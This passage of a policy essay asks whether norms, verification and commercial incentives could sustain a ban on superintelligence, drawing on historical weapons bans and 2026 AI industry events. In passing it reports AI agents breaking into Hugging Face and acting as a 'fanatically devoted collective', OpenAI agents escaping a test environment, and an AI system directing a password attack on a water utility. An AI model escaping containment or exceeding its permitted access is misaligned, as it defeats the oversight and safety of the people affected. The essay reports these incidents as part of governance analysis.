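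Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The public got these figures nine months after the change, and only because OpenAI chose to release them.

People still disagree about what happened. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly matched what was already public. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then the results of two years of research arrived at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts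 this. If gw is right, attentive outsiders can infer a good deal from gossip and release dates. But a government would need firmer evidence than such inferences to accuse another of breaking a treaty.

Pachocki hopes that companies will adopt common limits based partly on loss, and agree not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would catch progress from better methods, which a limit on compute misses, but it would miss progress made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,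 which came out almost three years later. An inspector who tracked only loss would have seen little progress over that time.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each uses its own data and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Nobody outside a company can measure its models' loss, so it could hide a model by not reporting that model's loss.

### How progress spreads

Many AI advances spread beyond the companies that made them, which leaves governments with more developers to watch. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much anyone could gain from published work alone. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period,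 and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, someone in 2025 needed about 44 times less compute than in 2019 to get the same score on a set of fairly easy tests. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of the amount at which European law assumes the greatest risks, so the figures may not hold for frontier models.

Developers also give away finished models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, anyone could download the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. DeepSeek cannot recall the downloaded copies, and their owners can train them further without telling anyone.

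A developer that keeps its weights secret can still lose much of its lead through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies said the campaigns began by late 2024 and greatly reduced the time and money the companies needed. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud services and resellers so that no single American company would see the whole pattern. The agencies recommended that American companies pool their information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

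The agencies work for one side in this rivalry, and they concede that distillation is also a legitimate research technique. Even so, the episode suggests that a limit on training could be hard to verify. A government could count every chip in a rival country and still misjudge that country's models, because some of the compute behind them was used in someone else's data center.

Ideas leak even when nobody publishes them. Hatz describes a study in which Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He expects that similar secrecy around AI would leave rival teams close behind.

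A ban would close some of these channels. Distillation and downloads mostly copy abilities that already exist, so they couldn't spread superintelligence if nobody had trained a superintelligent system. But better data and training methods would keep spreading, gradually bringing the banned system within reach of smaller groups.

### Counting chips

The most capable models currently require a great deal of hardware, which is the best reason to think violations could be seen. Hatz notes that several proposals would treat advanced chips much as inspectors treat fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs.

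A rough calculation shows why. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The number of chips needed to finish *C* operations in *T* seconds is

*N* = *C* / (4 × 10^14 × *T*)

Performing 10^27 operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as roughly 300,000 American homes. Newer chips would do the same work in smaller numbers, but the computation would still be hard to hide.

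Violations would not stay hard to hide. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer would soon need far fewer of the same chips to reach it.

| Years from now | H100 chips for the same ability | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 1 | 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 3 | 11,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |

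The last row would fit in an ordinary warehouse. But these savings apply to an ability that someone has already reached. If superintelligence takes more compute than any existing model, the first attempt may be a huge and conspicuous project, and only later ones would be easy to hide. If governments set up monitoring in time, it could then work best against the first attempt, which is the violation that matters most.

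*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme called the Compute Pause Button. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful models. A global registry would follow advanced chips from the factory through each sale. Sellers would check their customers' identities, as banks do, and confirm where the chips were after delivery. Some chips would have built-in limits. They might stop after a certain number of operations until an authority renewed their licence, or exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips. Auditors would compare the registry with what they found in data centers and read records of the chips' activity. The paper compares this to income tax, which employers withhold in advance and officials audit later.

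The registry would work well for detecting a missing shipment, or a shell company that had bought 50,000 chips. Its count of chips would also reveal little about anyone's research. Records of what the chips had computed would reveal far more, and companies and armies would resist handing them over.

The limit on connections might help with this, because it could make permitted data centers look different from forbidden ones. Vaynman and Volpe describe a similar case with rockets. A missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and civilian spacecraft, and refused the inspections the Americans wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, unlike the space rockets. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits. A data center whose chips could work together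 only in small groups could serve millions of customers but would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, and an inspector might confirm that without reading any records.

Much AI development would still escape these controls. A developer could stay below the compute limit with better methods, run reinforcement learning on a downloaded model, or use chips sold before the registry existed. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. But the panel can respond only to models it knows about, and developers who find a better method in secret have every reason not to tell the panel. Al Ramiah and colleagues also admit that some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready.

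### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, so it is a test of whether a norm can survive without one. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, whose use the Geneva Protocol had already forbidden. In War on the Rocks' *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Michelle Bentley quotes the convention's declaration that such weapons are "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and argues that the taboo is a major reason states have rarely used them.

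The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Despite the deaths, the violation went unproven for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

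Some people who broke the rule believed everyone else was breaking it too. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme, even though the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of a programme. In the earlier example's terms, his *c* had been close to zero for his whole career.

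Bentley argues that the exposure of Biopreparat strengthened the taboo. Other governments condemned the programme, and the United States did not restart its own. This fits the idea that a breach can lead others to reaffirm a rule, but the rule was under little strain. By the time Moscow admitted to the programme in the early 1990s, the Cold War was over. The United States had long since decided that it could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, so *g* was low throughout, at least for the Americans. Realists can also explain why armies avoid a weapon that may infect their own soldiers.

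Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss real violations while exposing the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This illustrates well the trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

Without inspections, the norm against using biological weapons largely held, but the norm against developing them failed for almost two decades in the Soviet Union, one of the countries that mattered most. The world survived this failure because the Soviet Union never used most of the weapons it made. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit development, and its supporters doubt that a finished system would remain in storage unused, as most of those weapons did.

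Pasechnik's defection suggests that insiders could also expose violations. Miller expects that people who had come to despise AI research would report offenders. Employees are the ones who would know, so those with this conviction could reveal some of the violations that satellites and registries miss. Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent, since it operated for about fifteen years before a senior insider talked, but its staff lived in a police state. An engineer in California who thought her company was breaking the rule could easily call a reporter, while one in a Chinese military laboratory would be in much the same position as Pasechnik.

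## Whether commercial competition wears restraint away

Governments decided whether to use nuclear and chemical weapons, and those that gave up chemical weapons did not lose customers as a result. With AI, as Chesterman observes, a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Restraint on AI therefore requires companies with competitors, investors and a payroll to hold back from building or releasing a model they could sell.

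Companies are in some ways harder to restrain than states. A company that holds back alone may lose its researchers and its funding, and its board can replace a chief executive whose scruples cost too much money. But a company also lives under a government that can punish it, while the great powers have no such authority above them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that American export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks in mid-2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. Companies need little conviction to obey a rule that a government enforces this firmly, but when enforcement is weaker, a good deal depends on how competition affects their scruples.

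### Two developers and one rule

Two hypothetical rival developers have agreed not to train models above some limit. The table gives invented figures for one developer's yearly profit, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival complies | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from complying | 10 | 0 |
| Profit from breaking the rule | 15 | 8 |
| Gain from breaking it, *g* | 5 | 8 |
| Expected penalty, *pF* | 2 | 2 |
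| Aversion needed to comply, *s* | 3 | 6 |

If its rival complies, a developer that breaks the rule takes some of the rival's customers and gains 5. If the rival breaks the rule, a developer that complies loses all its profit, so the gain from breaking the rule too rises to 8. The expected penalty offsets 2 of the gain in either case. The developer's own aversion to breaking the rule has to offset the rest, which is 3 if the rival complies and 6 if it doesn't.

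Without any aversion or penalty, each developer would break the rule whatever the other did, and both would earn 8 instead of 10. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure wherever the payoffs are like these. This situation is harsher than that of a government that wants to hold back provided its rivals do too. Proof from inspectors that the rival was complying would reassure such a government, but a company with an aversion of 2 would take it as a chance to get ahead.

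A developer whose aversion to breaking the rule is 4 will follow the rule if its rival does, but break it if the rival cheats. The least scrupulous company therefore has a lot of influence over the others. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of having an aversion of at least 3, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Once one of them cheats, the other four need an aversion of 6 to keep following the rule.

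Companies do meet each other again every year, which helps. They could all comply until somebody cheats, and then all stop complying for good. Leaving out conscience and penalties, the cheat earns 15 in the first year and 8 in each later year, instead of 10 every year. If *d* is the value a company puts on next year's profit relative to this year's, complying pays when

10/(1 − *d*) ≥ 15 + 8*d*/(1 − *d*)

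or when *d* is at least 5/7, about 71%. Most companies care about next year more than that. Dasdan derives a condition of the same kind, but treats it as an open question whether AI developers could sustain cooperation this way. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, *d* has to be about 85%. And if a one-year lead becomes permanent, there is no later year in which to punish anyone.

### Promises that depend on competitors

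Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will put in place before training or releasing a model. Three developers have since made parts of their frameworks depend on what their competitors do.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to admit this publicly and not to add meaningfully to the overall risk. Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it gave up its 2023 promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. It said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe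 was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued.

A company with an aversion between 3 and 6 would write this kind of promise, and its reasoning need not be cynical. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. But if three companies each make their restraint conditional on everyone else's, a fourth with no framework can release all three from their promises. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition has been met.

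A company also has to recognize when it has crossed its own line. In its framework, OpenAI has pledged to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might have reached that level. By the end of the month, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved but had not said whether it agreed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI did not concede, however, that a rule required the pause. Even a shorter pause would have done more to strengthen a norm if the company had publicly explained it as an obligation.

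Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes the reported change as streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now assesses all the risks together. This concern is reasonable, but a reorganization is weak evidence that anyone's scruples have weakened.

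The best evidence that some scruples are real is Anthropic's refusal, in early 2026, to remove safeguards that kept its models from being used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US government, which had asked for the change, then cancelled Anthropic's contract, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* recounts, and OpenAI took the work. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist the same pressure. OpenAI said its own agreement contained similar limits.

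Anthropic gave up money and accepted a conflict with its own government, so its *s* was clearly above zero for these uses. But the military still had a supplier after Anthropic refused, and a customer that can buy elsewhere has little reason to reconsider what it asks for.

### A letter, an essay and a lawsuit

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures a few days later (Willison, 2026), including those of Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it.

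None of the signatories promised to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and the company endorsed the result. The letter is unusually direct evidence about *g*, because it comes from people who know what their companies would lose. It is also convenient for those companies, since a developer that says it cannot stop alone can avoid explaining why it continues.

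Pachocki went further than the letter, saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies shared safety standards. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) calling on the companies to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

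On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea of slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. AI had started to speed up its own development that summer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". His plan had three steps and did not include a halt to training. Anthropic committed at once to the first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second, common limits on the rate of progress, needed other companies and some help from government, and the third needed the cooperation of authoritarian states. So the step Anthropic took alone was the one that would set it back least against its rivals.

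Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is slight evidence against the view that commercial interests always override restraint, although OpenAI could still go public later.

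Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they only wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its own share sale, with talk of a $30 trillion market. The Soviet Union had the same suspicion about the Baruch Plan. The leader in a race can sincerely believe in a slowdown and also gain the most from it.

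Under Amodei's own plan, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slowed any further, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the American companies lost that lead, the plan would leave them no room to slow down, however strong their scruples.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would dictate harm their customers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and that a slowdown makes a paid subscription worth less (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, but not to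 one company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies.

The plaintiffs have a point, because economists use the same mathematics of repeated play to explain how cartels keep prices high. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and a few approving posts on social media may not count as one. If they can, the companies' good intentions will be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an ethical rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that forbade members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids led to unsafe structures,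 but the court held that this did not justify restricting competition. Antitrust law can therefore force an American profession to give up a restraint that its members have internalized.

A company can legally slow down on its own, but doing so is expensive. Coordinating a slowdown with competitors would cost it less but may be illegal. OpenAI has slowed down alone more than once. Fortune reported in late September that the company's agents had escaped a test environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time. A few days later, several of the companies signed the White House accord, which commits them to audits but doesn't set a pace for development.

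### How the chemists changed sides

Commerce does not always defeat norms: the American chemical industry at first opposed the ban on gas but later stopped. When the Senate debated the Geneva Protocol in December 1926, the American Chemical Society lobbied against it alongside the American Legion and the army's Chemical Warfare Service, and the protocol went back to committee without a vote. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

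In 1997 the chemical industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, a strict treaty that subjects private factories to international inspection. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

Part of the explanation is that *g* had shrunk. In the 1920s, chemical manufacturers used the threat of gas to argue for tariffs and valued good relations with the army. By the 1980s, chemical companies earned very little from weapons and a great deal from plastics, drugs and pesticides. Their reputations had also become more fragile. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and that decade journalists traced ingredients of Iraq's chemical weapons to Western suppliers. The companies therefore did not want the public to associate them with nerve gas.

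The treaty's terms also gave chemical exporters a commercial reason to accept the ban. Companies had helped negotiators work out inspection rules that would protect trade secrets, and some had opened their own plants for trial inspections. Members of the convention also agreed to stop trading certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The American chemical industry's trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the treaty.

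Self-interest could explain all of this, but one episode suggests that some companies had also come to dislike the weapons. In 1990 the US Army needed the chemical thionyl chloride for a new type of nerve gas shell. The two American companies that made it, Mobay and Occidental Chemical, refused to sell, citing policies against contributing to chemical weapons. Officials considered forcing them to sell. In June, before the dispute was resolved, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that the United States and the Soviet Union would stop producing chemical weapons.

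The order was tiny for both companies, so even a very small *s* would have been enough for them to refuse it. Still, their refusal in 1990 held up a weapons programme because no third company was available to fill the order. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 apparently caused no such delay, because another company was available.

The chemical industry eventually joined the norm against chemical weapons, which is encouraging for AI. But diplomats, campaigners and frightened citizens spent seventy years building that norm, and the industry joined when the forbidden product no longer mattered to its profits. A frontier AI developer is in a different position, because its most capable model is its main product.

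### The trade Britain gave up

Slave traders, too, depended entirely on the act that was banned. British ships were carrying about half of all the Africans taken across the Atlantic when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and the navy spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' traders. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year, including lost trade, higher sugar prices and the ships. That share is roughly five times what rich countries now typically give in foreign aid.

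Some historians have argued that Britain gave up little because its Caribbean colonies were already in decline. Others, notably Seymour Drescher, have shown that the trade was still profitable and growing. Kaufmann and Pape agree with the second group, and they attribute the sacrifice to both religion and parliamentary politics. Evangelicals and Dissenters thought slavery was a national sin that corrupted Britain, so they cared more about cleansing their own country than about solidarity with Africans. They also held the balance between evenly matched factions in Parliament, which had to offer them something in return for their votes, and this allowed a minority with strong convictions to commit the whole country.

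Slave merchants had warned that foreigners would take over the business, the same warning that AI companies now give about China. The merchants were partly right, since ships carried well over two million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807, most of them to Brazil and Cuba.

How far conviction explains the eventual success depends on the country. Britain needed some force at first, since a few merchants treated the fines as a business expense until Parliament made slave trading a felony in 1811. After that, Britons rarely took part openly, although British firms went on selling goods to foreign slavers. Force mattered far more in Brazil, which outlawed the import of slaves in 1831 under British pressure. Brazilians joked that the law was "for the English to see", and the imports continued. In 1850, British warships began seizing slave ships in Brazilian harbours and Brazil passed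 a law that it meant to enforce. Arrivals fell from about 54,000 enslaved people in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

Naval force explains much of Brazil's compliance, but not why Britain sent the navy. In the terms of the inequality, *s* in one country produced *pF* in the others. Something similar could happen with AI if the leading country came to believe that nobody should build superintelligence and was willing to spend heavily on stopping others. The United States is the obvious candidate, but its president rejected the calls for regulation in September, and its companies make their restraint depend on their lead over China. The Royal Navy also had an easier job than an AI inspector would, because a ship full of captives is easy to recognize.

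Even in Britain, commerce weakened restraint somewhat. In 1846 Parliament began to phase out the duties favouring sugar from British colonies, and British households were soon buying cheaper sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Their demand encouraged the slave trade that the navy was trying to stop. The British had internalized a rule against trading in slaves much more thoroughly than a rule against profiting from slavery.

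### When companies defend a restriction

Companies seem most willing to defend a rule that binds their competitors equally. The Chemical Weapons Convention achieved this by restricting trade with countries that had not joined. A similar restriction on Chinese AI models would be harder to enforce, because customers can download some of them for free. Amodei's outline for a law would at least cover every frontier developer in the United States. Chesterman notes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal, so lobbying for a particular bill that would cost a company money is better evidence of sincere support than praising regulation in an essay.

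Restraint is also easier for a company that has something else to sell. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, the refrigerants and spray propellants that damage the ozone layer, and it fought restrictions on them for years. In 1986 it backed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. It was developing substitutes that cost more, so it could sell them widely only if the cheaper product disappeared. AI developers could likewise go on selling existing models and specialized tools under a ban on superintelligence, but their investors may not settle for that. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and a company whose share price depends on the expectation of a far more capable model would lose much of its value on the day a government banned that model.

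Liability, the duty to pay for harm, gives even a selfish company a reason to want careful rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly quotes Amodei's argument that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from ordinary lawsuits. Both think that liability is not enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only that fraction. Liability can therefore give companies a reason to prevent frequent, moderate accidents, but it does much less to prevent the worst ones, after which there might be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

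The remaining condition is a staff that refuses some kinds of work. AI companies are unusually exposed to such refusals because they depend on a small number of researchers whom their rivals would gladly hire. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise less than seven years later, in February 2025, when Hassabis and a colleague explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google had adopted its employees' restraint without fully internalizing it, and abandoned it when the competition grew.

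Staff pressure has returned since then. A researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, a few days before Amodei published his essay, as Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, relates. Amodei's own account of how recruits spread good practices relies on the same dependence on talent. (Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices mainly because they want to work there.)

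But pressure from employees weakens as the models improve. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, Axios reports. A company that needs fewer engineers has less to fear when some of them refuse to work on something, so researchers who want to make certain work impossible have more power to do so now than they will once a model can do that work.

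## Whether stigma needs a visible catastrophe

More researchers would probably refuse such work after a disaster. In his 2026 essay on Maas's book, Chesterman calls it a "harsh truth" that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks the chemical weapons taboo likewise owes a lot to the trenches of Ypres and Passchendaele.

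Chesterman allows that governments sometimes act before a visible catastrophe. They agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica and before doctors could attribute any particular death to it. But he finds AI less promising, because it develops quickly and governments don't agree on the problem or on acting together. Their attention has already shifted away from safety once. A summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 led several countries to set up AI safety institutes. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the next big meeting was about "AI Action" instead of safety.

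His claim is about institutions, and stigma doesn't always develop on the same schedule. Diplomats banned gas shells sixteen years before the gas attack at Ypres, and most Americans at first approved of the bombing of Hiroshima. A disaster doesn't produce a stigma by itself, though it greatly helps campaigners build one.

### What people remember

On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with mustard gas and nerve agents, killing several thousand people. Journalists soon arrived and photographed a man who had died in the street with a baby in his arms. Ali Hassan al-Majid, who directed the campaign, became known as Chemical Ali, and an Iraqi court later sentenced him to death for the attack. Kurds still commemorate the attack every March. Governments did little at the time, but the photograph makes it hard to call gas humane, as Liddell Hart once did.

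Disasters make less of an impression on the public when there is no film of them or no culprit. In 1933 the American airship *Akron* crashed at sea, killing 73 people. Four years later the *Hindenburg* burned in front of newsreel cameras in New Jersey, killing 36. Few people now remember the *Akron*, while the film of the *Hindenburg* helped end passenger travel by airship, though aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, several times as many as the fighting in the First World War, but it had no culprit and left few memorials.

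Many plausible AI disasters would have victims, but AI's role in them would not be obvious. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that ran the plant and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. If it had succeeded, residents might reasonably have blamed the attacker or the utility's security and hardly thought about AI. An epidemic started with AI's help would be even harder to trace. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, and they would struggle to prove that a chatbot had helped design a virus.

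Even a disaster with a clear culprit may lead to better testing without creating stigma. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in roughly 10,000 babies. Newspapers printed their photographs, and the public knew which company had developed the drug. The US Congress responded by making manufacturers prove that new medicines worked, but drug research did not become stigmatized. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for a cancer of the bone marrow.

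The disaster that campaigners against superintelligence fear most might leave nobody to remember it, so they would need an earlier one that was bad enough to shock people and small enough to survive. If, to use made-up odds, each year carried a 10% chance of such a warning and a 5% chance of the unsurvivable disaster, the warning would come first about two times in three. If a stigma then took fifteen years to form, roughly as long as the nuclear taboo took to prevail in Washington, and the yearly danger stayed at 5%, people would have only a 46% chance of surviving those years. The stigma would therefore arrive in time in about 31% of cases. A government could act faster than that, but waiting for a warning is a poor plan unless the worst case is very unlikely, and the warning itself would kill people.

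### Lasers and clones

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although no army had yet used them to blind soldiers on any scale. The International Committee of the Red Cross had spent several years asking eye specialists and military experts what such weapons would do. Then Human Rights Watch publicized American laser programmes, and a Chinese company offered a portable blinding laser at arms fairs. The US Defense Department, which had resisted a ban, changed its policy a few weeks before the conference.

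People could imagine the harm from blinding laser weapons without first seeing a catastrophe. Anyone can close their eyes and get some idea of the injury, and many countries had veterans who had lost their sight in earlier wars. Commanders could also imagine their own pilots being blinded once the weapons were on sale.

More than 100 states have joined the protocol on blinding lasers, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is confirmed to have used a banned laser in battle. But armies gave up very little, because they may still use lasers to measure distances, disable sensors or dazzle people temporarily, and a soldier can usually shoot an enemy he is close enough to blind. In 2023 the Philippines accused the Chinese coast guard of temporarily blinding a ship's crew with a laser, and China replied that it had used only harmless hand-held devices. The protocol also bans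 use and transfer but not development, so it is less restrictive than a ban on superintelligence would be.

The reaction against cloning people was even quicker. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning the next month, and by January 1998 nineteen European countries had signed a protocol against it. Nobody had cloned a human being, but Dolly proved that the technique worked in a mammal, and people already had a picture of what to fear from novels like *Brave New World*.

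This restraint has held in the United States with little law behind it. Congress never passed a ban, because its members couldn't agree on whether it should cover embryos cloned for research. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. In the inequality, *F* has been low in much of the country and *s* has been high. But *g* has also been low, since infertile couples have better options and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

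### The case of He Jiankui

Gene editing is a harder test, because some parents might want it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter, and a year later a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

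Neither girl had any known injury, so the breach itself shocked people. It had a culprit and involved two specific, though anonymous, children. It also had no good excuse, because doctors could already prevent the girls' father, who had HIV, from passing it on.

He Jiankui had prepared promotional videos and seems to have expected praise, so he had not internalized the prohibition. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some urged him to stop, but none raised the alarm in public. The norm led his colleagues to condemn him afterwards but not to expose him beforehand, which gives less reason to hope that AI researchers will report each other.

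The prohibition has mostly held since then. In a 2020 review, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly permitted it. But commercial interest is growing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. The company says it first wants to establish whether the technique is safe. Many scientists also object to embryo editing only until it is safe, much as Stuart Russell objects to superintelligence, so their opposition could fade as the technique improves.

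These cases show that a prohibition does not always need a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about restraint that requires a large sacrifice. The armies could still use rifles, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them, but frontier AI developers would be giving up their main product.

### A breach without casualties

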